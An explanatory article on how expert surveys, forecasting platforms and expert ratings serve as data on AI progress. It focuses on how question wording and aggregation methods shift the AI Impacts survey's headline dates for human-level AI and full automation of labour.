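# Expert forecasts, survey medians and expert ratings as data on AI progress

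## What expert judgement is, and how it differs from measurement

In writing about AI progress, an expert judgement is a number obtained by asking people. It may be a date, a probability, or the share of cases in which professionals preferred one piece of work to another. A measurement is a number obtained by applying a stated procedure to the thing itself, and other people can repeat and check it. Research institutes, companies and newspapers that track AI publish both, often together. For example, the same table may include a model's score on a coding test and the year in which researchers expect machines to match human workers.

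Suppose a dashboard carries these four rows, all of them invented:

| Indicator | This year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark, share of tasks solved | 71% | 58% |
| Survey of researchers, median year for human-level AI | 2044 | 2051 |
| Forecasting platform, date of the first general AI system | March 2033 | June 2035 |
| Legal memos, share of pairs in which experts preferred the AI's | 46% | 37% |

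Every row has a current value, an earlier value and a clear direction of change, but the four numbers were produced in quite different ways. For the benchmark, a researcher gave a model 500 programming tasks, and software ran the model's code and counted 355 passes. For the survey, 400 researchers each entered a year in a form, and an analyst took the median. For the platform, several hundred users entered probabilities for a range of dates, and the site's software combined them into one curve and reported its median. For the memos, lawyers read 300 pairs, each with one memo by a model and one by a colleague, and picked the model's 138 times.

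A benchmark score can change only if the model, the tasks or the scoring changes, whereas the date forecast by a survey can move seven years earlier just because different researchers responded.

### Three kinds of judgement

Survey dates, platform forecasts and expert ratings are all produced in the same five steps. Somebody chooses the people, words the question, collects the answers, combines them and publishes the result. The details of each step differ a good deal among the three.

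Survey organisers typically invite everyone who fits some rule, such as having published at a particular conference, and use the answers of whoever replies. They ask about events that may be decades off, then reduce hundreds of answers to one or two headline years.

People decide for themselves whether to take part in a forecasting platform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes how websites such as Metaculus and Manifold combine predictions from many forecasters and reward accuracy through scoring formulas or market prices. The platform also has to write resolution criteria, the rules that decide how a question will be settled. This is hard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as systems that perform most economically valuable work at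 or above human level. Nobody can settle a bet on that definition as it stands, so the platform substitutes a narrower, more concrete target. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, even if forecasters and survey respondents hold the same views.

In an expert rating, a person judges output that an AI system has already produced, either by passing or failing it or by comparing it with another output. A score built from such comparisons is a preference rating. In a pass-or-fail study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They report that on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models had roughly 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These percentages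 record whether people who know the job judged the work acceptable, whereas the coding benchmark score, which looks similar, records whether programs ran. Mertens and colleagues also use the ratings to make a forecast, projecting that if recent trends persist, models will reach 88%–97% success by 2030 on most text-based tasks, at "minimally sufficient quality".

Fields with a longer history of asking experts for probabilities have stricter requirements. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also requires organisers to review the available evidence, run the session in a way that counters psychological biases, and keep a record. Even these requirements rest partly on convention. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* compared organisers' options in health care and found that almost none of the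 standard recommendations had empirical support.

### Where the number can move

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 would answer 2060 and 200 would answer 2035. If 80 of the first group and 100 of the second reply, the middle answer is 2035, although four in five researchers think 2060. The low response rate of 18% doesn't cause this error by itself, because the middle answer would have been 2060 if 18% of each group had replied.

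A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. For example, half of the respondents might be asked for the year by which there is an even chance of human-level AI, and answer 2040. The other half, asked for the chance by 2040, might answer 30%, although consistency would require 50%. *Anchoring* occurs when a number, example or scenario that people see beforehand pulls their answers toward it. People first asked whether human-level AI will arrive before or after 2030 might typically answer 2038, while those first asked the same question about 2100 might typically answer 2065.

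Somebody then has to combine the answers. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the *mean* is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2060 and 2150, the median is 2035 and the mean is about 2061. If the person who answered 2150 had said 3000 instead, the mean would rise to about 2231, but the median would still be 2035.

People who are unsure of the year can give a *cumulative distribution*, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year (for instance, 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070). The year at which the curve reaches 50% is that person's median. "Median 2044" in a headline may therefore mean either the middle person's answer in a group or the 50% year on one curve. An organiser can also average the curves (20% by 2040 from one person and 60% from another gives 40%) and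 take the year at which the average reaches 50%, which need not match the middle person's year. An *aggregate forecast* is a single forecast produced from many by a stated rule of this kind.

Researchers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Out of 100 events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70 happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

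A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading each forecast, and a good one rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

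The squared error is useful because it makes exaggeration costly. If a forecaster's real belief is *q* and she states *p*, she should expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she states, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. If she believes the probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

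Forecasts cannot be scored or checked for calibration until the events resolve. AGI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a track record on it, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI.

### What a measurement has to pass

People expect a measurement to give the same result when repeated, to be checkable against the thing it measures, and to stay the same when irrelevant details change.

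Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. The French institute AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* page uses the first term for repetition with the same procedure, operators, equipment and place over a short time, and the second for repetition under changed conditions. A repeatable result can still be wrong. For example, a bathroom scale with a jammed needle shows 70 kg every morning, and only testing it with a known weight will reveal the fault. Stability is the requirement that a room should measure the same with a red tape measure as with a blue one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* record a version of this requirement from Frigerio and colleagues, who take objectivity to be the consistency of outcomes across different environments.

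A survey median can be a reasonably good measurement of opinion. A second random sample from the same population should give a similar median, and the organisers can look for non-response bias. A median of 2044 works less well as a measurement of the year in which human-level AI arrives, because nobody can check it yet, and it is also unstable if a change of wording shifts it by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that large shifts from seemingly unimportant changes in wording suggest that even the aggregate answers to their own survey are not an accurate guide.

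Expert ratings are easier to check, because the memo exists and a second lawyer can read it. We can then compute *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often two judges of the same item reach the same verdict. If two lawyers choose the same memo in 70 out of 100 pairs, they agree more often than the 50 expected by chance, but far less often than we would require of two thermometers. Agreement also measures only repeatability, not accuracy. Both lawyers may favour long memos, and there is no reference memo of known quality against which to detect that bias.

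Benchmarks only partly count as measurement. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that a benchmark, unlike a ruler, measures an abstract quality only indirectly, with no definite metric behind it. This raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a test captures what it claims to measure.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement and describes the choices involved. To measure how much demeaning text a system produces, researchers first have to choose which social groups count and define "demeaning". They then have to turn the definition into things they can observe, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal. Finally, someone has to count those sentences, and if people do the counting, the researchers must choose between sociolinguists, members of the groups and crowdworkers. Human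 judgement can thus be part of the measuring instrument, and Wallach and colleagues hold that measuring an abstract concept "necessarily means making choices".

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows how benchmark builders handle those choices. It reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Of the articles that defined what they were testing, 47.8% used a contested definition. Human ratings were part of the scoring in 13% of the benchmarks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, small differences in score are easy to misread. If the 500 tasks in the invented coding benchmark are a random sample of possible tasks, the 71% score has a sampling error of about four points either way, so a rival's 69% is little evidence that the rival is worse.

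These percentages are themselves partly expert judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. I think the broad finding still holds, but the decimal places deserve little weight.

Physical measurement also involves decisions. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* points out that the official definition of the quantity under study is now the quantity *intended* to be measured, so analysts must decide what that is and state it. It adds that results for the same quantity in the same material often disagree, possibly because laboratories understate their uncertainties.

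So judgement and measurement differ in degree, but the difference can be large. On the coding benchmark, people make their choices before the model runs, and anyone who has the tasks can redo the count. A survey date is calculated from opinions about the answer, and repeating the survey yields more opinions. The legal memos fall somewhere between these two.

### Why trackers use judgement at all

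Measurement cannot answer some questions. No one can measure what will happen in 2044. Software can count the words in a legal memo and check that its citations exist, but a lawyer has to judge whether the memo would serve the client.

Some decisions also have to be made before the evidence is available. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers experts' probabilities a valuable addition to other evidence for public policy. But he thinks experts should be asked only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision, and he warns against using their judgements as a cheap replacement for that research. By this standard, a survey about when human-level AI will arrive is reasonable, but a survey about how much faster programmers work with an AI assistant is harder to justify, because researchers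 could time the programmers instead.

Defenders of using expert judgement can point to its long record in other fields. According to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on ice sheets and sea-level rise, experts' probabilities have been central to risk analysis for over 50 years in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanic hazards, where data are always scarce. Analysts there validate the probabilities and give more weight to experts who perform well. The paper also warns that people who give up on structured methods tend to fall back on unstructured ones, such as a discussion among colleagues around a table. This is a good argument for eliciting judgements carefully, but a weaker one for trusting dates for AGI, because validation needs questions with known answers that resemble the one of interest, and it is unclear which questions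 those would be.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, to their knowledge the largest survey of its kind. They write that AI experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Grace and colleagues still defend asking them, because familiarity with the technology puts researchers among the people best placed to guess, and because averages of many noisy guesses have sometimes been fairly accurate in other settings. They leave open whether such averages are accurate about when AI milestones will be reached.

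## The AI Impacts surveys: how wording moves the median date

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is one round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the first round was the world's 16th "most discussed" of 2017. The main questions have stayed nearly unchanged, and in every round the organisers have randomly assigned respondents different versions of them. We can therefore compare how far the median date moves between rounds, as opinion changes, with how far it moves within a round, when only the wording differs.

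### How the survey asks for a date

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. In 2022 the organisers invited researchers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two, so the added venues probably don't explain much of the change between 2022 and 2023.

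For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Each respondent sees one of two versions of the questions throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities version, the form supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent enters the number of years until the milestone becomes that likely. In the fixed-years version, the form supplies the years and the respondent enters the probabilities. For human-level AI, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used 10, 20 and 40 years from the date of the survey.

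The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, with the two versions of the question weighted equally.

Because respondents are randomly assigned a version of the question, the groups should hold the same views on average, apart from sampling noise. A large difference between their answers must then come from the questions.

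### Two descriptions of nearly the same event

The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways, and different people answer each. In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 forecast when full automation of labor (FAOL) would.

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when people could build machines to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither date depends on whether employers buy the machines.

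On a natural reading, HLMI implies FAOL. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as reconciling accounts, advising clients and signing off returns. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of these, and the same goes for every other job. FAOL must then be at least as probable as HLMI by any given date, so its 50% year should be the same or earlier.

Every round of the survey has found the reverse. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports those for the fourth. Portfolio says the fourth round's paper, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The brackets show how many years each date is from the year of the survey.

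| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 56 years |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and some accounts still use that figure. Grace and colleagues attribute the one-year difference to small changes in code and data cleaning.

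The two groups' forecasts were much closer at the early end of the curves. In 2023, the group asked about HLMI gave it a 10% chance by 2027, and the group asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later. Their 50% dates were 69 years apart.

Respondents' answers already put FAOL far in the future before any curves were averaged. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median respondent put a 10% chance of FAOL 50 years away, a 50% chance 100 years away and a 90% chance 200 years away. Such round numbers suggest that respondents meant "a very long time" rather than that they had calculated a date.

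Most headlines about the survey use the HLMI date. When Grace announced the 2022 results in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she acknowledged that the headline forecast "biasedly" leaves out the answers on FAOL, which she called conceptually similar. That year, a tracker using the FAOL question would have shown readers 2164 instead of 2059.

### What might explain the gap

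In *AI Impacts Survey*, the newsletter writer thezvi asked whether researchers really expect AI that can do everything better than people, followed by several generations in which the world doesn't use it. The survey doesn't show that anyone holds this view, because different people dated HLMI and FAOL. A respondent asked for both dates might well have noticed the conflict and changed one. But because the survey assigned the questions at random, the conflict does show that researchers from the same community give very different answers depending on which description they read.

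Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Portfolio reports that the organisers were still unsure of the explanation after the 2024 round. They have suggested several possible explanations, which have quite different implications for which date deserves more trust.

Respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A job also involves switching between tasks, noticing which one comes next and taking responsibility for the result, so a researcher might expect machines to master each task long before they can do the whole job. On this view, the two questions are about different events, and the gap partly reflects a real difference in what respondents expect. But the definition of HLMI covers "every task", which includes running an accounts department for a year.

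The preprint of the 2023 paper adds that respondents might picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. One survey result counts somewhat against this. The FAOL group had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and they most often named computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Some of these jobs need manual skill, especially surgery, but respondents who saw physical work as the main obstacle to automation would presumably have named more plumbers and roofers.

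A second possible explanation is that only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who fear a war or a collapse in funding would then rightly give later dates for FAOL.

The 2023 HLMI curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so if it climbs evenly, it reaches about 30% in 2037. The FAOL curve is at 10% that year. If the two events are really the same, fear of disruption has to explain the drop from 30% to 10%, so respondents would have to see at least a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within 14 years. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the average one probably isn't. The clause could explain some of the gap but still leave most of it unexplained.

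The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. They therefore already had a late date in mind when they reached the FAOL question, and since it covers all occupations, they had to give a date at least that late to be consistent. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first.

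This could be ordinary anchoring, in which case the FAOL dates are too late. Or looking for the hardest case could be the right way to answer a question about "every" task, and people who skip this step may give HLMI dates that are too early. We can't tell which from the survey results. Researchers could learn more in a future round by first asking a random half of the HLMI group the questions about single jobs.

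Finally, respondents may have answered a question about adoption despite the instruction not to. Businesses take decades to replace equipment, and laws and unions can slow them further, so the date when human work actually disappears would be much later than the date when automating it becomes technically feasible. Sarma and colleagues, who study AGI forecasts, seem to have misread the question this way when summarising the survey. They describe the FAOL estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of the instruction. This is weak evidence about the respondents, since Sarma and colleagues weren't taking the survey, but it suggests that busy respondents could make the same mistake as specialists who had time to check the definition.

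The same survey offers a third way to estimate a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Suppose someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance. At the same pace, the remaining four fifths will take 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. I put some weight on this, but not a lot, because the calculation assumes a constant pace and concerns one area at a time, whereas HLMI requires every area to reach human-level performance.

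### Naming the year or naming the probability

The two versions of the HLMI question use the same definition but produce different dates. In 2023, people who received the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. For people who received the fixed-years version, it was 34 years away, in 2057. The published date, 2047, lies between the two.

The definition, the condition about disruption and the survey date were the same for all respondents. The only difference was whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. So this gap, unlike the one between HLMI and FAOL, can't be due to respondents having different events in mind.

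The reason for this is less clear. The fixed-probabilities version may lead people to assume that HLMI will become likely and to consider only when, while the fixed-years version leaves more room to doubt that it will happen at all. Another possibility is that the listed years act as anchors. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as a sensible range and spread their probabilities across it, keeping the high ones for the later years.

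The fixed-years version also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. That's reasonable, but it makes 2047 partly a product of the weighting. An organiser who had used only one version, as many surveys do, would have published a date seven years earlier or ten years later, with no sign that the wording had affected it.

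### What a trend can still show

The most widely reported result of the 2023 round was that the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier in one year. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities moves the date by 17 years, and the choice between tasks and occupations moves it by 69. Comparing a 2022 survey that used one wording with a 2023 survey that used another could therefore show a large shift in either direction, even if no researcher had changed their mind.

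Comparing survey rounds is much safer when the wording stays the same. If a question makes everyone's answer later by a similar amount each time, the error largely cancels when we subtract one round's median from the next, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy will still show correctly that you have lost two kilos.

For their significance tests, Grace and colleagues compared only respondents who had received the fixed-probabilities version in both years, and used a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. The change was statistically significant for both HLMI (*p* = .0001) and FAOL (*p* = .0052). Even the longer of the two 2023 figures for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

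The two definitions show similar proportional changes when the medians are measured as years from the survey. From 2022 to 2023, HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a drop of 37%, and FAOL went from 142 to 93, a drop of 35%, although the HLMI date fell by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. From 2023 to 2024 the drops were 25% and 20%. It is as if the wording multiplied the distance by about four and left the proportional change alone. The gap between the two dates narrowed from 69 years in 2023 to 56 in 2024, but this doesn't show that the two questions are converging, because FAOL was still about four times as far away as HLMI.

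The pattern doesn't hold between 2016 and 2022, when HLMI moved closer, from 45 years away to 38, while FAOL moved further off, from 120 to 142. Both of those rounds were much smaller than the 2023 one, so noise may explain the divergence. Either way, I wouldn't claim much about how opinion moved in that period, whereas the shortening since 2022 appears under both definitions.

Forecasts for specific milestones changed less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. On average, their 50% dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, so their dates had less room to move than the HLMI date did. Still, the small average change is evidence against reading the 13-year shift in HLMI as a general speeding-up of everything researchers expect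 from AI.

The median date can move between surveys even when the wording stays the same. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions in 2023, which could matter because the job questions may have influenced answers about FAOL. The mix of respondents can also change. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a round with a larger share of them would give an earlier date even if nobody's opinion had changed.

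Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of changing respondents. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did this in a separate survey in late 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They recontacted researchers who had taken part in the 2016 round and asked them about HLMI again. If the date moves within such a group, a different mix of respondents can't be the reason. However, people who agree to answer a second time may hold different views from those who decline.

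## The same survey reanalysed: how answers become one headline year

Question wording and the mix of respondents both affect survey answers, and the way analysts turn those answers into a single year can also change the headline date. Adamczewski used the same 2023 answers as Grace and colleagues and changed only the processing. Grace and colleagues had published 50% dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, while Adamczewski got 2073 for the two combined.

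He also made the calculation easier to repeat. The earlier analyses used a collection of code notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. He replaced them with an open codebase. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his report to anyone interested in analysing experts' estimates.

### From three points to a curve

Grace and colleagues cleaned the 2023 data before drawing any curves. They removed answers from 196 people in which the probability fell for later years, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. They changed 2033 to 10 when someone typed the calendar year instead of a number of years, and they recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

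That leaves three points per person. For HLMI, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities version were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. In the fixed-years version, they were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

An analyst interested in only one version could report these raw answers. Combining the versions is harder, because one group supplied years and the other supplied probabilities. HLMI and FAOL also use different fixed years, with the last one 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it for consistency. To combine the answers, the analyst needs each person's probability for every year, and so has to draw a curve through or near that person's three points.

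Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*ᵏ⁻¹ *e*⁻ˣ d*x*, with the integral running from 0 to *t*/*θ*.

Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The two numbers to choose are the shape *k* and the scale *θ*. Changing *θ* stretches or squeezes the whole curve along the time axis. Changing *k* alters the curve's proportions, for example how many times longer it takes to reach 90% than 50%.

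A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass through two points but not three. If someone says 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50, only one gamma curve passes through both points, and it reaches 10% after about five and a half years. The fit is nearly perfect if this person's 10% answer was 5 years, which was the median answer. If it was 15 years, every gamma curve will miss at least one of the three answers.

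The software then picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, Σ(*p*ᵢ − *F*(*t*ᵢ))², where *p*ᵢ is the probability attached to year *t*ᵢ. Adamczewski found that in the poor fits this rule tends to match two points closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. That multiplies the odds by several hundred, yet the squared error is only about 0.01, the same as for a curve that shows 60% where the person said 50%.

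He argues for the log loss instead,

−Σ[*p*ᵢ log *F*(*t*ᵢ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) log(1 − *F*(*t*ᵢ))],

which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Counting only the excess over a perfect fit, the move from 90% to 99.98% costs about 26 times as much as the move from 50% to 60%. With this rule the worst fits improve a good deal. He also tried other standard families of curves, and a "flexible" family of his own that passes through all three points exactly. The flexible curves are proprietary and come from a paid tool, which would be a drawback if the headline date depended on them.

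None of these changes moves the aggregate curve much, even though Adamczewski estimates that squared error fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. He says he doesn't fully understand why, beyond the fact that most of the fits were acceptable. Part of the explanation is probably that the next step averages probabilities. An error from 90% to 99.98% is enormous in odds but only about ten percentage points in probability, and an error of that size in one person's answer barely changes an average over 1,714 people.

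### Averaging the curves or taking the middle one

Once everyone has a curve, the analyst can either pick a year and combine people's probabilities for it, or pick a probability and combine the years in which their curves reach it.

Averaging the years doesn't work because answers can't be earlier than the present but have no upper limit, so a few huge ones swamp the rest. In the raw HLMI data, the average answer for a 90% chance is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50. Four people typing "never" would be enough to produce an average that high among the roughly 870 who received that version.

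Adamczewski considers three rules for combining the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ that *n* people give for the same year. The table applies them to two groups of two people.

| Rule | Formula | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Median | middle value after sorting (for two people, halfway between them) | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O*/(1 + *O*), where *O* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) and *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) | 3.2% | 1.0% |

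In the first group, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1/891, the square root of that is about 0.0335, and converting back to a probability gives 3.2%. If the more sceptical person goes from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds. Whether this sensitivity is an advantage depends on how literally to take the 0.1%, which may be the considered estimate of someone who has studied the matter or just a way of saying "no" for someone filling in a form quickly.

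The geometric mean of odds doesn't work with the survey data. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole group's odds zero even if everybody else said 99%. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the group to 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0% in the fixed-years version. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0 or 1 in any given year that the software treats them as exactly 0 or 1.

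One fix is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, for example by raising probabilities below 1% to 1%. But the result then depends heavily on the cut-off, so Adamczewski used this method only for exploration. He found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks this discards a lot, given that the form included questions about people's 10% and 90% years.

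That left the mean, which all previous analyses had used, and the median. The median has the advantage of giving the same result whether it is taken over people's probabilities for a given year or over the years by which they reach a given probability. For example, the median probability by 2060 is at least 20% exactly when at least half the group give a probability of 20% or more by 2060, which is also exactly when the median year for 20% is 2060 or earlier.

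The mean and median can differ a lot when opinions are lopsided. Suppose five people put the probability of an event by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the two high answers pull the mean up to about 32%. For 2100, the same people answer 30%, 85%, 95%, 99% and 100%. The median is 95%, but the one low answer pulls the mean down to about 82%. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises more steeply and ends higher. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations in the survey.

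The pattern is strongest for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Even for 2500, when a majority is nearly certain, enough respondents remain doubtful to lower the mean. If a quarter of a group gives an event a 0% chance of happening by some year, the group's mean for that year can't exceed 75%.

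The FAOL figures come from Adamczewski's rerun of the earlier method, which gave 2110 at the 50% point instead of the published 2116.

| Question and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The bottom row differs from the others in using the median and in pooling HLMI with FAOL, and the table lets us separate the two effects. In 2110, the mean curve is at 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so pooling them with equal weight and taking the mean would give 65%. The pooled median passed 80% in 2103. In 2048, the pooled mean would be about 35%, compared with 20% for the pooled median. But in 2073, straight-line interpolation puts the pooled mean at about 47%, close to the median's 50%.

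So pooling moved the 50% year from 2047 to 2073. Using the median had little effect on the middle of the curve and mainly drew in the two ends. This fits Adamczewski's results for the separate questions, where his method and the earlier one give very similar 50% years for each.

This matters because he advises against quoting the 50% year alone. His shortest suggested summary is that experts think full automation "is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That range is narrow because he took the median, and his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low". He says the mean is also reasonable and that he chose the median merely for a convenient property. With the mean, the same pooled answers would give a range that starts well before 2048 and ends well after 2110. A reader who sees only the suggested summary can't tell how much the range depends on using the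 median, the choice he is least confident in.

### How sure we are of the average, and how far people disagree

Published charts of the survey show the average curve with a thin band around it, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. An analyst can compute such a band with the *bootstrap*, which means drawing a new group of respondents at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, recalculating the average, and doing this many times. The band covers the middle 95% of the recalculated averages. It shows how much the average might have differed if other respondents had been picked at random from the same population.

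Individual answers are spread far more widely than the confidence interval for their average. In the fixed-years version, people gave HLMI an average 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. About 857 people received this version. With that many answers between 0% and 100%, the confidence interval can't extend much more than three percentage points either side of the average. Inviting four times as many researchers would halve the interval but wouldn't narrow the spread of individual answers.

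Grace and colleagues explain in a chart caption that the band for 2023 is thinner than the one for 2022 because the sample grew, not because respondents' predictions converged. They also drew a random selection of individual curves behind the average. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, wrote in its short summary of the results that individuals "disagreed a lot". Adamczewski accepts that Grace and colleagues understood the band correctly, but worries that casual readers might not.

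He replaced the band with a shaded area covering the middle half of respondents. For 2048, with HLMI and FAOL pooled, that area runs from 1% to 60%, meaning a quarter of respondents gave automation by then less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, it runs from 25% to 100%. A wider range would have been more conventional, but the middle 95% of curves cover almost the entire chart.

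He is more confident in this change than in any of his others, and it is hard to see a good objection to it. The label needs some care, though, because part of the spread comes from different people answering different questions. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. The 4%-to-75% range is better evidence of real disagreement, since everyone in that group had the same definition and the same fixed years.

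Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree with one another. The survey asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

### Which date gets quoted

The preprint's abstract gives the 50% dates for both HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint to see which dates they repeated. Eleven contained no numbers from the survey, one gave only an extinction-risk figure, and one gave dates for two narrower tasks. Of the other seven, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

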